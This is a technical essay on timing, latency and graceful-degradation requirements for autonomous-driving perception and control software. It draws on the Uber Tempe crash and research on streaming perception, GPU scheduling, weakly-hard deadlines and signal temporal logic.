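Uber's software in the Tempe crash contained two delays that a faster model would not have removed. One was the one-second pause before emergency braking, which Uber called "action suppression". The other came from a limit on how abruptly the software could apply the brakes. According to the NTSB, deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s² that Uber allowed.

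With full braking from the first instant, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph, so the deadline for a complete stop would have been about 1.4 seconds before impact. With the gradual build-up, it would have needed about 40 metres, so the deadline was about 2.05 seconds before impact. The software detected that the pedestrian was fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, about 0.85 seconds too late to stop within its own limits.

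The brakes themselves could slow the car faster. Police in Tempe determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. It had about 23 metres left, so braking could have started roughly a tenth of a second late and still stopped the car in time. A real car would probably have used up that tenth of a second while the braking force built up, but it would have hit the pedestrian at a much lower speed.

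The pause was worse than a one-second delay. It began only when avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than Uber allowed. When it ended, the software braked hard only if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. But the car got closer to the obstacle during the pause, so if a person stayed in its path, the permitted braking would still be insufficient. The software would then only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

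A car can sometimes avoid a collision by slowing down without stopping. Volvo had equipped the vehicle with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. A requirement can therefore set a deadline for stopping and still require the car to brake after that deadline, to reduce the harm.

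Uber's concern about false alarms was legitimate. Waiting for five images before braking guards against them just as waiting for one second does, and either delay has to fit into the time the situation allows. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s² per second, and let the software brake hard even when it could no longer prevent a collision. The faster build-up alone would have shortened the stopping distance in Tempe from about 40 metres to 30. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in only about 9 metres, so the software can wait until an object is much closer before deciding.

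## Meeting the deadline without losing accuracy

Waiting for several images before braking reduces false alarms, but it takes time the car may need to stop. Suppose a detector wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of images and recognises a real one in 90%, and that its errors in different images are independent. If the car brakes only after five consecutive detections, the probability of a false alarm falls from 1% to 10⁻¹⁰ (0.01⁵). At 30 images a second, five images take 167 ms. But the detector recognises a real obstacle in all of the first five images only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Each miss restarts the count, so the average wait is about seven images, or 231 ms.

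A looser rule is faster but raises more false alarms. If the car needs only three detections in any five images, it confirms 99.1% of real obstacles within 167 ms. The probability of three or more false detections in five images is about 10⁻⁵. At 108,000 images an hour, the car could therefore brake unnecessarily about once an hour, compared with about once in ten years of continuous driving under the stricter rule.

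A more accurate model helps less than its score suggests if it is slower. Suppose a larger model recognises the obstacle in 98% of images but processes only 15 images a second. It takes 333 ms to process five images and has a 90% chance of recognising the obstacle in all five. In the same time, the smaller model processes ten images and has an 89% chance of detecting the obstacle in five consecutive images. If the deadline is 200 ms, the larger model cannot confirm the obstacle in time, because it can process only three of the five images it needs.

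A poster of a pedestrian may fool the detector in every image, in which case waiting for five confirmations delays the car without preventing the false alarm.

### Scoring an output when it arrives

A component can meet separate limits on accuracy and response time and still report wrong positions. If a team measures accuracy on recorded images and response time in another test, neither test measures how far road users move while the component is computing. In 100 ms, a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres, while an oncoming car at 40 mph travels 1.8 metres. If the component must place road users to within half a metre, a delay of 100 ms is acceptable for the pedestrian but not for the car. A joint requirement covers both accuracy and response time by requiring that the latest available output always place each road user within half a metre of its current position.

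Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, turned this idea into a test. Let ŷ_j be the component's j-th output and s_j the time at which it finishes. For every time t_i for which the testers have the true state y_i, they take the most recent output,

φ(t_i) = the largest j with s_j < t_i,

and calculate an ordinary accuracy score from the pairs (y_i, ŷ_φ(t_i)). Until a new output arrives, the previous one counts again. In an example in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), a slow detector's output for the first image counts as its answer for the third, and it skips the second image altogether.

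On city driving video at 30 images a second, Li and colleagues report that average precision fell from 38.0 offline to 6.2 in the streaming test. Tracking objects between detections, forecasting their movement and choosing which images to process raised it to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of GPUs (the processors that usually run neural networks) raised it only to 20.3. They conclude that the problem remains whatever the hardware, but this is too broad. The extra GPUs in their simulation worked on more images at once, but each image took as long as before. A GPU that finishes each image sooner would reduce the delay itself.

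A detector can sometimes deliver fresher results by waiting. Suppose images arrive every 33 ms and each takes 50 ms to process. When the detector finishes the first image, the second is already 17 ms old. If it processes that image immediately, the result will be 67 ms out of date when it arrives. If it waits 17 ms for the third image, the result will arrive 17 ms later but be only 50 ms out of date.

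A model's streaming score depends on the hardware it runs on. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 3D object detectors in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*. On a fast GPU, BEVFormer scored 0.310 and BEVDet scored 0.289. On an older, slower GPU, BEVFormer fell to 0.074, while BEVDet fell only to 0.254. A team that chose between them by their scores on the fast GPU would have picked the worse model for a car with the slower one.

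Prediction can compensate for some of the delay. *DaDe* (2022) warns that a detector trained to predict exactly one image ahead can fail badly when processing takes longer than the interval between images. Peng and colleagues instead predict each object's path, then use the measured processing time to find its position on that path. On an onboard computer, their method kept about 80% of its offline performance. But prediction cannot locate a pedestrian the camera has not yet seen, so the requirement still needs a separate deadline for first detection.

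### Ways to save time

An early-exit network can stop partway through and return the answer it has reached by then. *BlankSkip* (Marra, Motetti and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for object detection on tiny drones whose computers run on about one watt. A small classifier inside the detector checks each image for objects of interest, and the detector stops if the classifier finds none. This raised average throughput by up to 24% and lowered mean average precision by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, images in which the classifier finds an object still go through the whole network, so early exit does not speed up the images that matter most to the deadline. If the classifier wrongly judges an image to be empty, the drone misses the object. A requirement for this design has to limit those misses and set a response time for images that do not exit early.

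Other early-exit designs choose where to stop according to the time left. *UniExit* (2026) reports that its software met over 95% of deadlines when running a single workload. At 30 images a second, a 5% miss rate would mean 5,400 late results an hour. To use an early exit in a safety function, engineers need an upper limit on the time to the first exit and evidence that the answer it gives is accurate enough to use alone. They should test that answer on crowded scenes, which often need the most computation and leave the least time for it.

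Reducing the image resolution also saves computation, but it makes small objects harder to recognise. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) measured this effect in a simulator where the network controlled the car, with 12 drives per setting. At the same response time, lowering the resolution to three quarters in each dimension made the car run more red lights but had little effect on how often it left its lane.

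They then added delay. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed nearly every drive. Problems increased sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car collided in at least 83% of drives. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of delay, because at 100 ms and above the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match.

Finally, they let the car switch to full resolution near traffic lights and accept the longer delay only there.

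| Resolution | Delay | Drives with a collision | Red lights run | Average lane crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 50 ms | 2 of 12 | 42 | 6.7 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 of 12 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Full | 100 ms | 1 of 12 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Three quarters | 100 ms | 3 of 12 | 43 | 11.3 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 of 12 | 17 | 10.8 |
| Full | 150 ms | 7 of 12 | 18 | 66.5 |

Switching gave the best overall results in both comparisons. The drop in red-light violations is convincing, but with only 12 drives, all without a collision, the collision probability could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The switch also relied on traffic-light positions taken from the simulator. Weng and Yun suggest using a map instead, but a map may not show temporary lights at roadworks. They switched to full resolution 5 metres from a light. A car braking at 4.9 m/s² can stop within that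 distance only if it is travelling at about 16 mph or less. A requirement for a real car would have to specify an earlier switch and what happens if the trigger fails.

A third option is to send images to a more powerful computer elsewhere, as in the braking tests by Sharma and colleagues. Jacobellis, Ulhaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeDelayed* that wireless links will always have occasional long delays, so a system with a strict deadline needs a complete model on board. In their design, the large remote model learns to predict what will be useful a few images later, and the small onboard model adds this information to its analysis of the current image.

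In tests on labelling every pixel of driving videos, the design scored 6.4 points higher than the small model alone and 9.8 points higher than the larger remote model alone when the round trip took 100 ms. The larger model scored 3.4 points lower than the small one because its answers arrived late.

If the remote information doesn't arrive, the onboard model continues without it. Engineers therefore have to show that the onboard model meets the safety requirement by itself, without counting the 6.4 points. Jacobellis and colleagues trained the remote model for delays of up to 167 ms, so the component should discard information older than that unless the team has tested it with longer delays. The reduced modes that the car's designers have planned determine what it may still do during a long outage.

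### Scheduling and the worst-case execution time

A car's computer may run several neural networks at once, and a scheduler decides which one runs first. Engineers call a deadline hard if the system must always meet it and soft if a miss only reduces quality. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) use a learned scheduler to fit in as much work with soft deadlines as possible, without relying on it to meet the hard deadlines.

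Before operation, their system builds a reference schedule in which every hard task finishes in time even if each step takes as long as it can. For one task that repeats every 20 ms and another that repeats every 50 ms, the schedule covers 100 ms and then repeats. During operation, the learned scheduler proposes what to run next. A fixed program accepts the proposal only if a test shows that all remaining hard tasks can still finish on time. Otherwise, the system follows the reference schedule and drops the soft work in the proposal. The researchers prove that this protects the hard deadlines however badly the learned scheduler performs.

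The proof depends on each step's worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. Blanco and colleagues base their bounds on profiling, which means running the steps and timing them. But the longest time measured may not be the longest possible. If a step exceeds its assumed bound, the proof no longer applies to that run.

A typical image network without early exits performs the same operations on every image of a given size, so its operation count is easier to bound than that of many programs. The time those operations take is harder to bound because neural networks usually run on GPUs.

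A GPU's timing is hard to predict partly because an ordinary processor, the CPU, usually controls its work. For every image, the CPU detects the new data, starts the GPU, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that interrupts, the operating system's scheduler and the GPU driver can delay each of these steps. *MultiVic* (2025) adds that programs interfere with one another in the GPU's shared memory, and proposes a processor designed for predictable timing instead.

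GPU makers also disclose only part of how their products work. *DARIS* (Babaei and Chantem, 2025) notes that estimates of worst-case execution time tend to be much too long when several networks share a GPU. Running one network at a time makes the estimates more reliable but wastes much of the GPU's capacity. Their scheduler uses the longest recent execution time instead. It missed no high-priority deadlines in the main experiments, but Babaei and Chantem say they cannot guarantee it will meet them all.

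Sinha and colleagues at the GPU maker NVIDIA use the CPU only to start the program. The GPU then checks for new images and processes them by itself. In a system that sends camera images to a display, this cut the variation in the software's processing time from 1.70 ms to 0.01 ms, and the variation from camera to display from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms. These are measurements, not proven bounds, though a fixed loop on the GPU should be easier to analyse.

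### Keeping other programs out of the way

Partitioning reserves part of a GPU for one program. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on NVIDIA hardware. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on some large GPUs, separates the processing units and the memory. Green Contexts also work on small onboard computers, but they reserve only processing units, so programs still share memory.

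The researchers first found the highest rate at which each network could run without missing its time slot in three batches of 1,000 runs. They then ran a second network alongside each one at increasing rates and counted the missed slots. With MIG, a medium-sized network missed almost none, but a larger one missed some at high rates, so even MIG does not isolate programs completely.

Green Contexts failed to isolate the networks on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small onboard computer. Running two networks together brought it close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock speed dropped to about half. On a larger computer with more power available, isolation was nearly as good as with MIG. A timing requirement should therefore specify the GPU type, the power supply and the other programs running.

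Partitioning the GPU can also slow a network down. On the Orin Nano, the largest image classifier processed 33 images a second with the whole GPU and 18 with half of it. The time per image rose from about 30 to 56 ms, which would miss a 50 ms deadline even though the partition makes the response time steadier. Martín and colleagues want to run several networks on one GPU and have them vote on each output, a protection suggested in ISO/IEC TR 5469, but the vote is useful only if all the networks finish in time.

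If a neural network isn't isolated from other programs, they can delay its answers without changing them. Swami (2026) showed this in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* by running an image classifier on a computer from the same Jetson family. The classifier ran on the GPU and, for comparison, on the CPU, with a time limit of 100 ms per image. Other programs then loaded the CPU, memory, wireless connections and disk. Each condition had ten trials of 500 images.

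Swami counted an output as unstable if the probability of any class differed by more than 0.05 from its value without load. He found no unstable outputs in any condition. The average response time stayed at 10.6 ms on the GPU, but on the CPU it rose from 14.5 ms without load to 104 ms under the combined load. Under that load, the slowest 1% of CPU responses took more than 165 ms.

The average response time did not reveal the problem at lighter loads. With the CPU only a quarter loaded, responses took 33 ms on average, a third of the limit, but the slowest 1% took more than 111 ms. The CPU version would have passed a test of accuracy alone in every condition, and would have failed a test of accuracy and average response time only under the combined load.

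The outputs stayed stable, as expected, because a busy processor performs the same arithmetic, only later. The experiment shows why accuracy tests need timing tests beside them, but it does not measure how medical devices behave, because Swami used a general image classifier in place of a medical model and chose 100 ms as a representative limit. The two versions also used different software and numerical precision, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the GPU. The GPU's steady timing does not contradict the clock-speed drop that Martín and colleagues saw, because Swami's small network ran only ten times a second while theirs ran at full speed.

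### Why a percentile is not enough

A component's tail latency is the response time that only a small, stated share of runs exceeds. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) describe a standard benchmark for car computers that uses the 99.9% tail latency, the time that one run in 1,000 exceeds. They chose this percentage partly because a stricter one needs more runs, and they wanted a test to take about a day, not weeks. The benchmark also sets a minimum accuracy, but participants measure accuracy and speed in separate runs, so it does not test whether an output is still correct when it arrives.

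At 30 images a second, a component whose 99.9th-percentile latency just meets the deadline can be late for 108 images an hour. A tracker can bridge the gaps if the late images are scattered, but if all 108 come in a row, a car at 40 mph travels 64 metres in 3.6 seconds without a new result. The percentile is the same in both cases. The slow runs in Martín's and Swami's experiments had causes that can persist, such as a reduced clock speed or a busy processor, so engineers should not assume that late images will be scattered.

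A worst-case execution time (WCET) below the deadline rules out late images. If engineers cannot establish such a bound, they can limit the pattern of misses. *SAW* (2020) describes a common form of this limit, the (m, K) constraint, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive runs. Real-time engineers call such limits "weakly hard" because they allow some misses but still support firm guarantees.

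A limit of one late image in any ten guarantees a maximum time for confirming an obstacle, which a 99.9th-percentile limit does not. Suppose the car needs five consecutive detections and the model recognises the obstacle in every image it processes on time. In the worst case, the fifth image is late and the count starts again, but the next five must all be on time, so the car confirms the obstacle within ten images, or 333 ms. This guarantee holds even though the limit permits up to 10,800 late images an hour, 100 times as many as the percentile limit.

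Engineers can also limit consecutive misses directly. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) defines a constraint that forbids n consecutive misses in any window of m runs. The number of misses allowed depends on what the machine does when no new command arrives. In *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020), the machine repeats its last command, which lets engineers calculate the delay for each pattern of misses and check that the control loop stays stable. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends such analysis to different ways of handling a late computation.

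These methods count every on-time result as a success, but a learned detector can give a wrong result on time. A stricter requirement allows at most one late or wrong output in any ten consecutive images. The detector from the opening example would violate this requirement in 26% of ten-image windows even if it were never late, because it misses a real obstacle in 10% of images. If the faster version of a model gives too many wrong answers to meet the requirement and the more accurate version gives too many late ones, the team has to change the model, the hardware or the situations in which the car may drive.

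### Models that take half a second or more

The conflict is sharpest for the large models that researchers have recently begun using for driving. Vision-language-action models build on language models to turn images into driving plans, and world models learn to predict how a scene will develop. Huang, Wan and colleagues timed both kinds on a workstation GPU in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026). These models took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds per plan, while older driving networks took 0.063 to 0.085 seconds.

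The researchers then set deadlines in a simulator and made the car repeat its last command whenever a plan was late. With a 500 ms deadline, a model called SimLingo collided on 80 to 90% of routes, although it had no collisions in another test without this limit. ORION, another model, needed about 1,020 ms per plan, so it missed every deadline and never left the start.

Reusing old commands did more harm than reusing old images. Collisions stayed near their usual level when the researchers froze the camera image in random bursts of up to one or three seconds but let the model keep planning with the car's current speed and position. A repeated steering command soon becomes wrong as the car moves, while a car that tracks its current position can follow a planned path for longer. The comparison is uneven because the images were fresh between bursts, but it shows that a timing requirement must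 specify what the car does while it waits.

Huang and colleagues also tested five models in a real car on a 143-metre route, at no more than 4 m/s and with a safety driver. The car followed planned paths. Each model had 1.2 seconds to turn a camera image into a finished plan, and was required to meet this deadline in at least 95% of cases. The benchmark score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and comes from tests on recorded drives.

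| Model | Benchmark score | Met the timing requirement | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | No | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | No, by 4 ms | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.1 | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | None | Yes | 5 of 5 |

The two models with the highest scores completed no trips, but delay may not be the only reason. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that 4 ms cannot explain ReCogDrive's failures. LTF still completed all three trips when they delayed its plans by an extra second, which made the plans about 2.3 seconds old, roughly the age of the images behind DriveVA's plans. LTF did fail with two extra seconds of delay, when the researchers blacked out its side cameras, and after they trained it further on local driving data. DriveVA had only a front camera, so its narrower view may have contributed to its failures, although DriveVLA-W0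 completed four trips with the same view.

The low speed also made the deadline lenient. In 1.2 seconds the test car covered at most 4.8 metres, whereas a car at 40 mph would cover 21.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about where to measure response time. DriveVA's network took 1.03 seconds per plan, which would have met the deadline, but preparing the images, waiting for the next one and passing on the plan brought the total to 1.50 seconds. For three of five models, the network's own running time also differed by more than 10% between the laboratory and the car, even with the same type of GPU and the same inputs.

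## Specifying what the system does when it cannot perform fully

If a driving model needs 1.5 seconds to produce a plan and the car has only 1.2, the car needs a fallback. It also needs one when a camera fails, a computer overheats or fog hides the road. Graceful degradation is a planned reduction in what the system does that preserves its most critical safety functions. Engineers have to specify it as carefully as normal operation, because the system will rely on it when conditions are already bad.

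Machine-learning researchers use "graceful degradation" more narrowly. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) defines it as limiting the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. For example, a model that cannot identify an object exactly may report a broader category. A car can brake for an "obstacle" without knowing whether the obstacle is a cyclist, but someone still has to specify that the car should brake.

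### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that car engineers use these three terms inconsistently. Some call a system fail-operational if it keeps its full function after a fault, others if it keeps a core function only until it reaches a defined state. The researchers distinguish the terms by three properties of the system after a fault, including whether it reaches its nominal performance, the level expected without a fault.

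| Behaviour after the fault | Poses no unreasonable risk | Provides its function | Reaches nominal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either | Either |

Their main example is a car without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, turn the wheels together. Suppose motor A develops a fault and its protection mechanism stops it from applying torque. If motor B can supply all the torque the car normally needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can only get the car to the roadside, where the trip ends, the automated driving system is fail-safe. Motor A is fail-safe in all three cases, because it stops working without hindering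 B.

A system is fail-operational or fail-unsafe only with respect to a stated fault or combination of faults. A steering system may be fail-operational when one motor fails but fail-unsafe when both motors lose a shared power supply. A requirement that "the steering shall be fail-operational" is therefore incomplete without a list of faults. Some systems also have no fail-safe option. Operators can shut down a hydrogen transfer, but an aircraft in flight needs its flight controls.

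The taxonomy covers faults and assumes that the specification is sufficient, which leaves a large gap for AI components. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be running exactly as its developers built it. Stolte and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Engineers therefore need triggers based on performance and operating conditions as well as on faults.

### What a degradation requirement contains

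This example uses invented figures and the stopping formula from the deadline calculations, with braking at 4.9 m/s² and a 10% distance margin. A car that sees obstacles at 50 metres has 0.69 seconds to react at 40 mph and 1.28 seconds at 35 mph. If its GPU overheats and slows down, raising the total response time from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, the car can no longer drive safely at 40 mph but still can at 35 mph.

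| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The GPU's clock speed falls below 90% of normal, or two of any ten results are more than 0.6 seconds old |
| Functions kept | Lane keeping and braking for obstacles, but no lane changes |
| Performance floor | Obstacles detected at 50 metres, with a total response time of at most 1.2 seconds |
| Time for the transition | The car starts to slow within 0.1 seconds and reaches 35 mph within 1.5 seconds |
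| Duration | At most ten minutes, after which the car parks |
| Conditions for return | Normal clock speed and no result older than 0.5 seconds for a full minute |

The transition time matters because the car is most at risk just after the fault. Suppose an obstacle comes into view at 50 metres as the GPU slows down. If the car immediately begins to slow at 2 m/s², and brakes fully once it recognises the obstacle, it stops about 5 metres short. If it first waits two seconds in case the GPU recovers, it hits the obstacle at about 14 mph. A falling clock speed is also a better trigger than late results, because late results appear only after the car has lost time.

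Engineers can use the risk budget to calculate how long a system may keep running after a partial failure. Suppose a car has two steering motors, each of which fails independently once in 100,000 hours, and the car drives on for T hours after the first failure. The rate at which both fail is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × T, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × T per hour of driving. If the car may lose its steering at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, T can be at most five hours. That gives the driver time to reach a garage, but the repair can't wait until the next annual service.

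The conditions for returning to full operation should be stricter than the conditions for leaving it. If both use the same clock speed as the threshold, the GPU may cool down when the car slows and heat up again when it accelerates, making the car switch back and forth between the two modes.

### Signal temporal logic

Engineers can write such timed requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), in which a formula describes how measured quantities, called signals, change over time. Most formulas combine simple comparisons, such as "thrust > 100", with two operators:

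- □[a,b] φ, read "always", means that φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- ◇[a,b] φ, read "eventually", means that φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.

The operators can be nested. The lane-keeping requirement that the position error must not stay above 0.66 metres for longer than 1.43 seconds becomes, for an hour of driving,

□[0,3600] ◇[0,1.43] (error ≤ 0.66).

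At every moment in the hour, the error must be back within the limit no more than 1.43 seconds later.

STL also measures how far a signal is from violating the requirement. This satisfaction margin, written ρ (and called "robustness" in the STL literature), follows from a few rules:

- ρ(x > c) = x − c
- ρ(□[a,b] φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the interval
- ρ(◇[a,b] φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) in the interval

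The margin is positive when the signal satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. For example, □[0,1] (thrust > 100) requires a thrust above 100 newtons throughout the next second. If the readings are 110 and 80 newtons, their margins are 10 and −20, and the requirement's margin is the lower of the two, −20. If the limit were 70 newtons, the requirement's margin would be 10.

### Degradation as the smallest weakening

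*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) describes a method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, that uses the satisfaction margin to choose how far a system should degrade. Engineers usually program degradation and recovery separately and then need more logic to coordinate them. This method weakens a requirement to degrade the system and strengthens it again to recover, so one program can do both.

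The test case is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. Murky water can hide the pipeline and thrusters can fail. The vehicle has two requirements:

- visibility < 20 ⇒ ◇[0,5] (distance to pipeline < 10)
- □[0,1] (thrust > 100)

Under the first requirement, when visibility falls below 20 metres, the vehicle must come within 10 metres of the pipeline within 5 seconds to regain visual contact. The designer also sets the weakest acceptable versions of the requirements, which allow 15 seconds and require 50 newtons. The software may choose any value in between. One requirement is weaker than another if every behaviour that satisfies the stronger one also satisfies the weaker one. For example, the 15-second limit is weaker than the 5-second limit because any dive that meets the 5-second limit also meets the 15-second limit.

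When visibility drops or a thruster fails, the software chooses new parameter values p′ and a sequence of actions that together minimise

ρ(φ(p′), s) − ρ(φ(p), s),

where φ(p) is the current requirement, φ(p′) the weakened one and s the predicted signal. The prediction must start from what the sensors have recorded and follow a model of how the vehicle moves. It must also satisfy the weakened requirement, and p′ must stay within the designer's range. When conditions improve, the software solves the mirror-image problem and strengthens the requirement as far as it can. Both are mixed-integer linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing software can solve.

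Suppose the vehicle is 24 metres from the pipeline and can approach at no more than 2 metres per second. After 5 seconds it is still 14 metres away, so the margin is −4 and it cannot meet the original requirement. It comes within 10 metres just after 7 seconds, so the smallest sufficient weakening sets the time limit at just over 7 seconds, not 15. This leaves almost no spare time, and a current that slows the vehicle slightly will make it late. Chu and Garlan's model ignores currents, though their software replans repeatedly to limit the effect of such errors.

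Ideally, the software would degrade whenever the environment could make the requirement impossible to meet. Checking for this continuously takes too much computation, so the software instead reacts to a list of events the designer has chosen. The method automatically determines how much the software degrades, but people must still foresee which events should trigger this.

In 100 randomly generated simulator scenarios, the researchers compared their method with TOMASys, an existing framework that selects from responses fixed at design time, such as diving several metres. With their method, the satisfaction margin, summed over degradation and recovery, was about twice as high for the visibility requirement and also higher for thrust. However, they calculated the margin against the weakest acceptable requirement, so regaining contact after 14 seconds still counted as a success.

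The length of pipeline inspected is better evidence, because it does not depend on the requirement. The vehicle inspected 86 metres on average, compared with 50 metres under TOMASys. The standard deviation between runs was also larger (37 metres against 23), but about the same relative to the average. Chu and Garlan attribute the gain both to planning actions by prediction and to adjusting the requirements. They did not test the same planning with fixed requirements, so the share due to weakening the requirements is unknown.

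The method also added 0.35 seconds on average to a control cycle of 0.5 seconds. The researchers saw no disruption, but an average does not show that the slowest calculation finishes in time. In under 2% of adaptation cycles, the solver found no solution. The researchers suggest simplifying the model, widening the range of permitted requirements or adding a simple fallback response. For a safety function, only the fallback is acceptable without a new hazard analysis, because a wider range permits worse behaviour.

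### Why the floor must be fixed

If software can weaken a requirement whenever it is hard to meet, the system may never violate it. If the time allowed to regain contact has no maximum, any dive that ends near the pipeline satisfies the requirement for some allowed time. A monitor would never raise an alarm, and testers could never report a failure.

Setting a fixed minimum level of performance solves this. If the limit can vary only between 5 and 15 seconds, regaining contact after 16 seconds is a violation. Any response within 5 seconds is also within 15, so the software may accept exactly the behaviours that meet the 15-second limit. The 15-second limit is therefore the real safety requirement, and the 5-second limit is a performance target. The hazard analysis has to show that 15 seconds without contact is acceptable, even if the software rarely takes that long.

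The floor needs two additions. The first is a limit on the total time without contact in any period of, say, ten minutes. Without this limit, a moment of contact would restart the count, as with runs of wrong frames in lane keeping.

The second addition is a check on combinations, because two floors may be acceptable separately but not together. A dive takes about 1.4 times as long at half thrust, so a vehicle that reaches the pipeline in 12 seconds at 100 newtons needs about 17 seconds at 50 newtons. It would then meet the thrust floor but miss the 15-second limit.

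Chu and Garlan say that their method is poorly suited to non-negotiable safety-critical requirements, such as collision avoidance. If a car must react within 0.69 seconds to avoid an obstacle, changing the limit to one second in its software does not help. The car can give up something else, however. In the overheating example, it drives 5 mph slower so that it still meets the unchanged requirement to stop before an obstacle.

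### Taking hardware from less critical functions

Functions that must survive a computer failure need a second computer to run on. With active redundancy, a copy of each critical program runs all the time, occupying hardware that is rarely needed. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) proposes letting non-critical programs, such as entertainment, use the computing time reserved for backups until a computer fails. The car then shuts those programs down and starts the critical backups in their place.

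A simulation of the method modeled a car with ten computers and 40 programs, and varied how many of the programs were critical. The computers had 1,750 time slots in total, and the programs needed 1,000 of them without backups. With a balanced mix of critical and non-critical programs, the method needed 80% fewer extra slots than active redundancy. If there are 20 programs of each kind, active redundancy takes 500 extra slots, so an 80% cut would reduce that to 100. The critical programs had the same mean time to failure under both methods.

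The non-critical programs became less reliable, because the failure of a computer they did not run on could now stop them. With 30 critical programs, the non-critical programs' mean time to failure was 55.6% lower than under active redundancy. At that point, active redundancy had used every slot, while the new method had room for five more critical programs.

Keeping each program's tasks together improved reliability even more than adding backups. Each program consisted of five tasks, which the simulation at first scattered across several computers, so the failure of any one computer could stop the program. Keeping the tasks together raised the mean time to failure of programs without backups from about 25 to almost 100 time units, which was longer than for critical programs that had backups but whose tasks were scattered.

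These results cover computers that fail independently and at the same rate, so they don't apply to wrong outputs from a learned model, which a copy on another computer would repeat. Starting a backup can also interrupt the function. If a car's obstacle detector takes one second to restart at 40 mph, the car travels 18 metres without new detections, so the degradation requirement must limit the restart time. Engineers also need to check which programs are really non-critical. A link to remote staff may have no safety role in normal driving but become essential once the car has stopped and needs help.

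How much backup hardware a car needs also depends on what it must do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a self-driving car with 18 main parts and set separate performance floors for continuing to drive and for only coming to a stop. Perception had to keep 70% of the intact design's performance to continue and 50% to stop, while control had to keep 90% and 80%. Safety and fallback functions had to keep 100% in both cases.

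The design failed the researchers' safety check when the car had to keep driving after sensor failures. The largest shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog without radar. The same design passed when the researchers required the car to stop, rather than continue, after a camera, lidar or radar failure. All the figures are invented to demonstrate the method. The analysis makes stopping look better than it is, because the cost model leaves out interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, and the safety check covers the car's remaining abilities but not the danger that a stopped car creates for others.

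### When a minimal risk condition is not safe

Standards documents differ on whether a car that has reached its minimal risk condition is safe. Stolte and colleagues report that the draft of ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a fault, equates the minimal risk condition with a safe state. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two, and Stolte and colleagues agree. The minimal risk condition is the state that the car's safety mechanisms bring it to, and the remaining risk may be unacceptable. Engineers must show that this risk is acceptable for each place and situation in which the car might stop.

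The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows what can happen when a stopped car moves again to reach a supposedly better stopping place. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (IoT M2M Council) reports that Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to analyse the causes, found that the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the two collided. Exponent blamed three errors for the car moving on instead of making an emergency stop: it failed to detect the pedestrian's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and located itself incorrectly (Roy, 2024, for Reuters).

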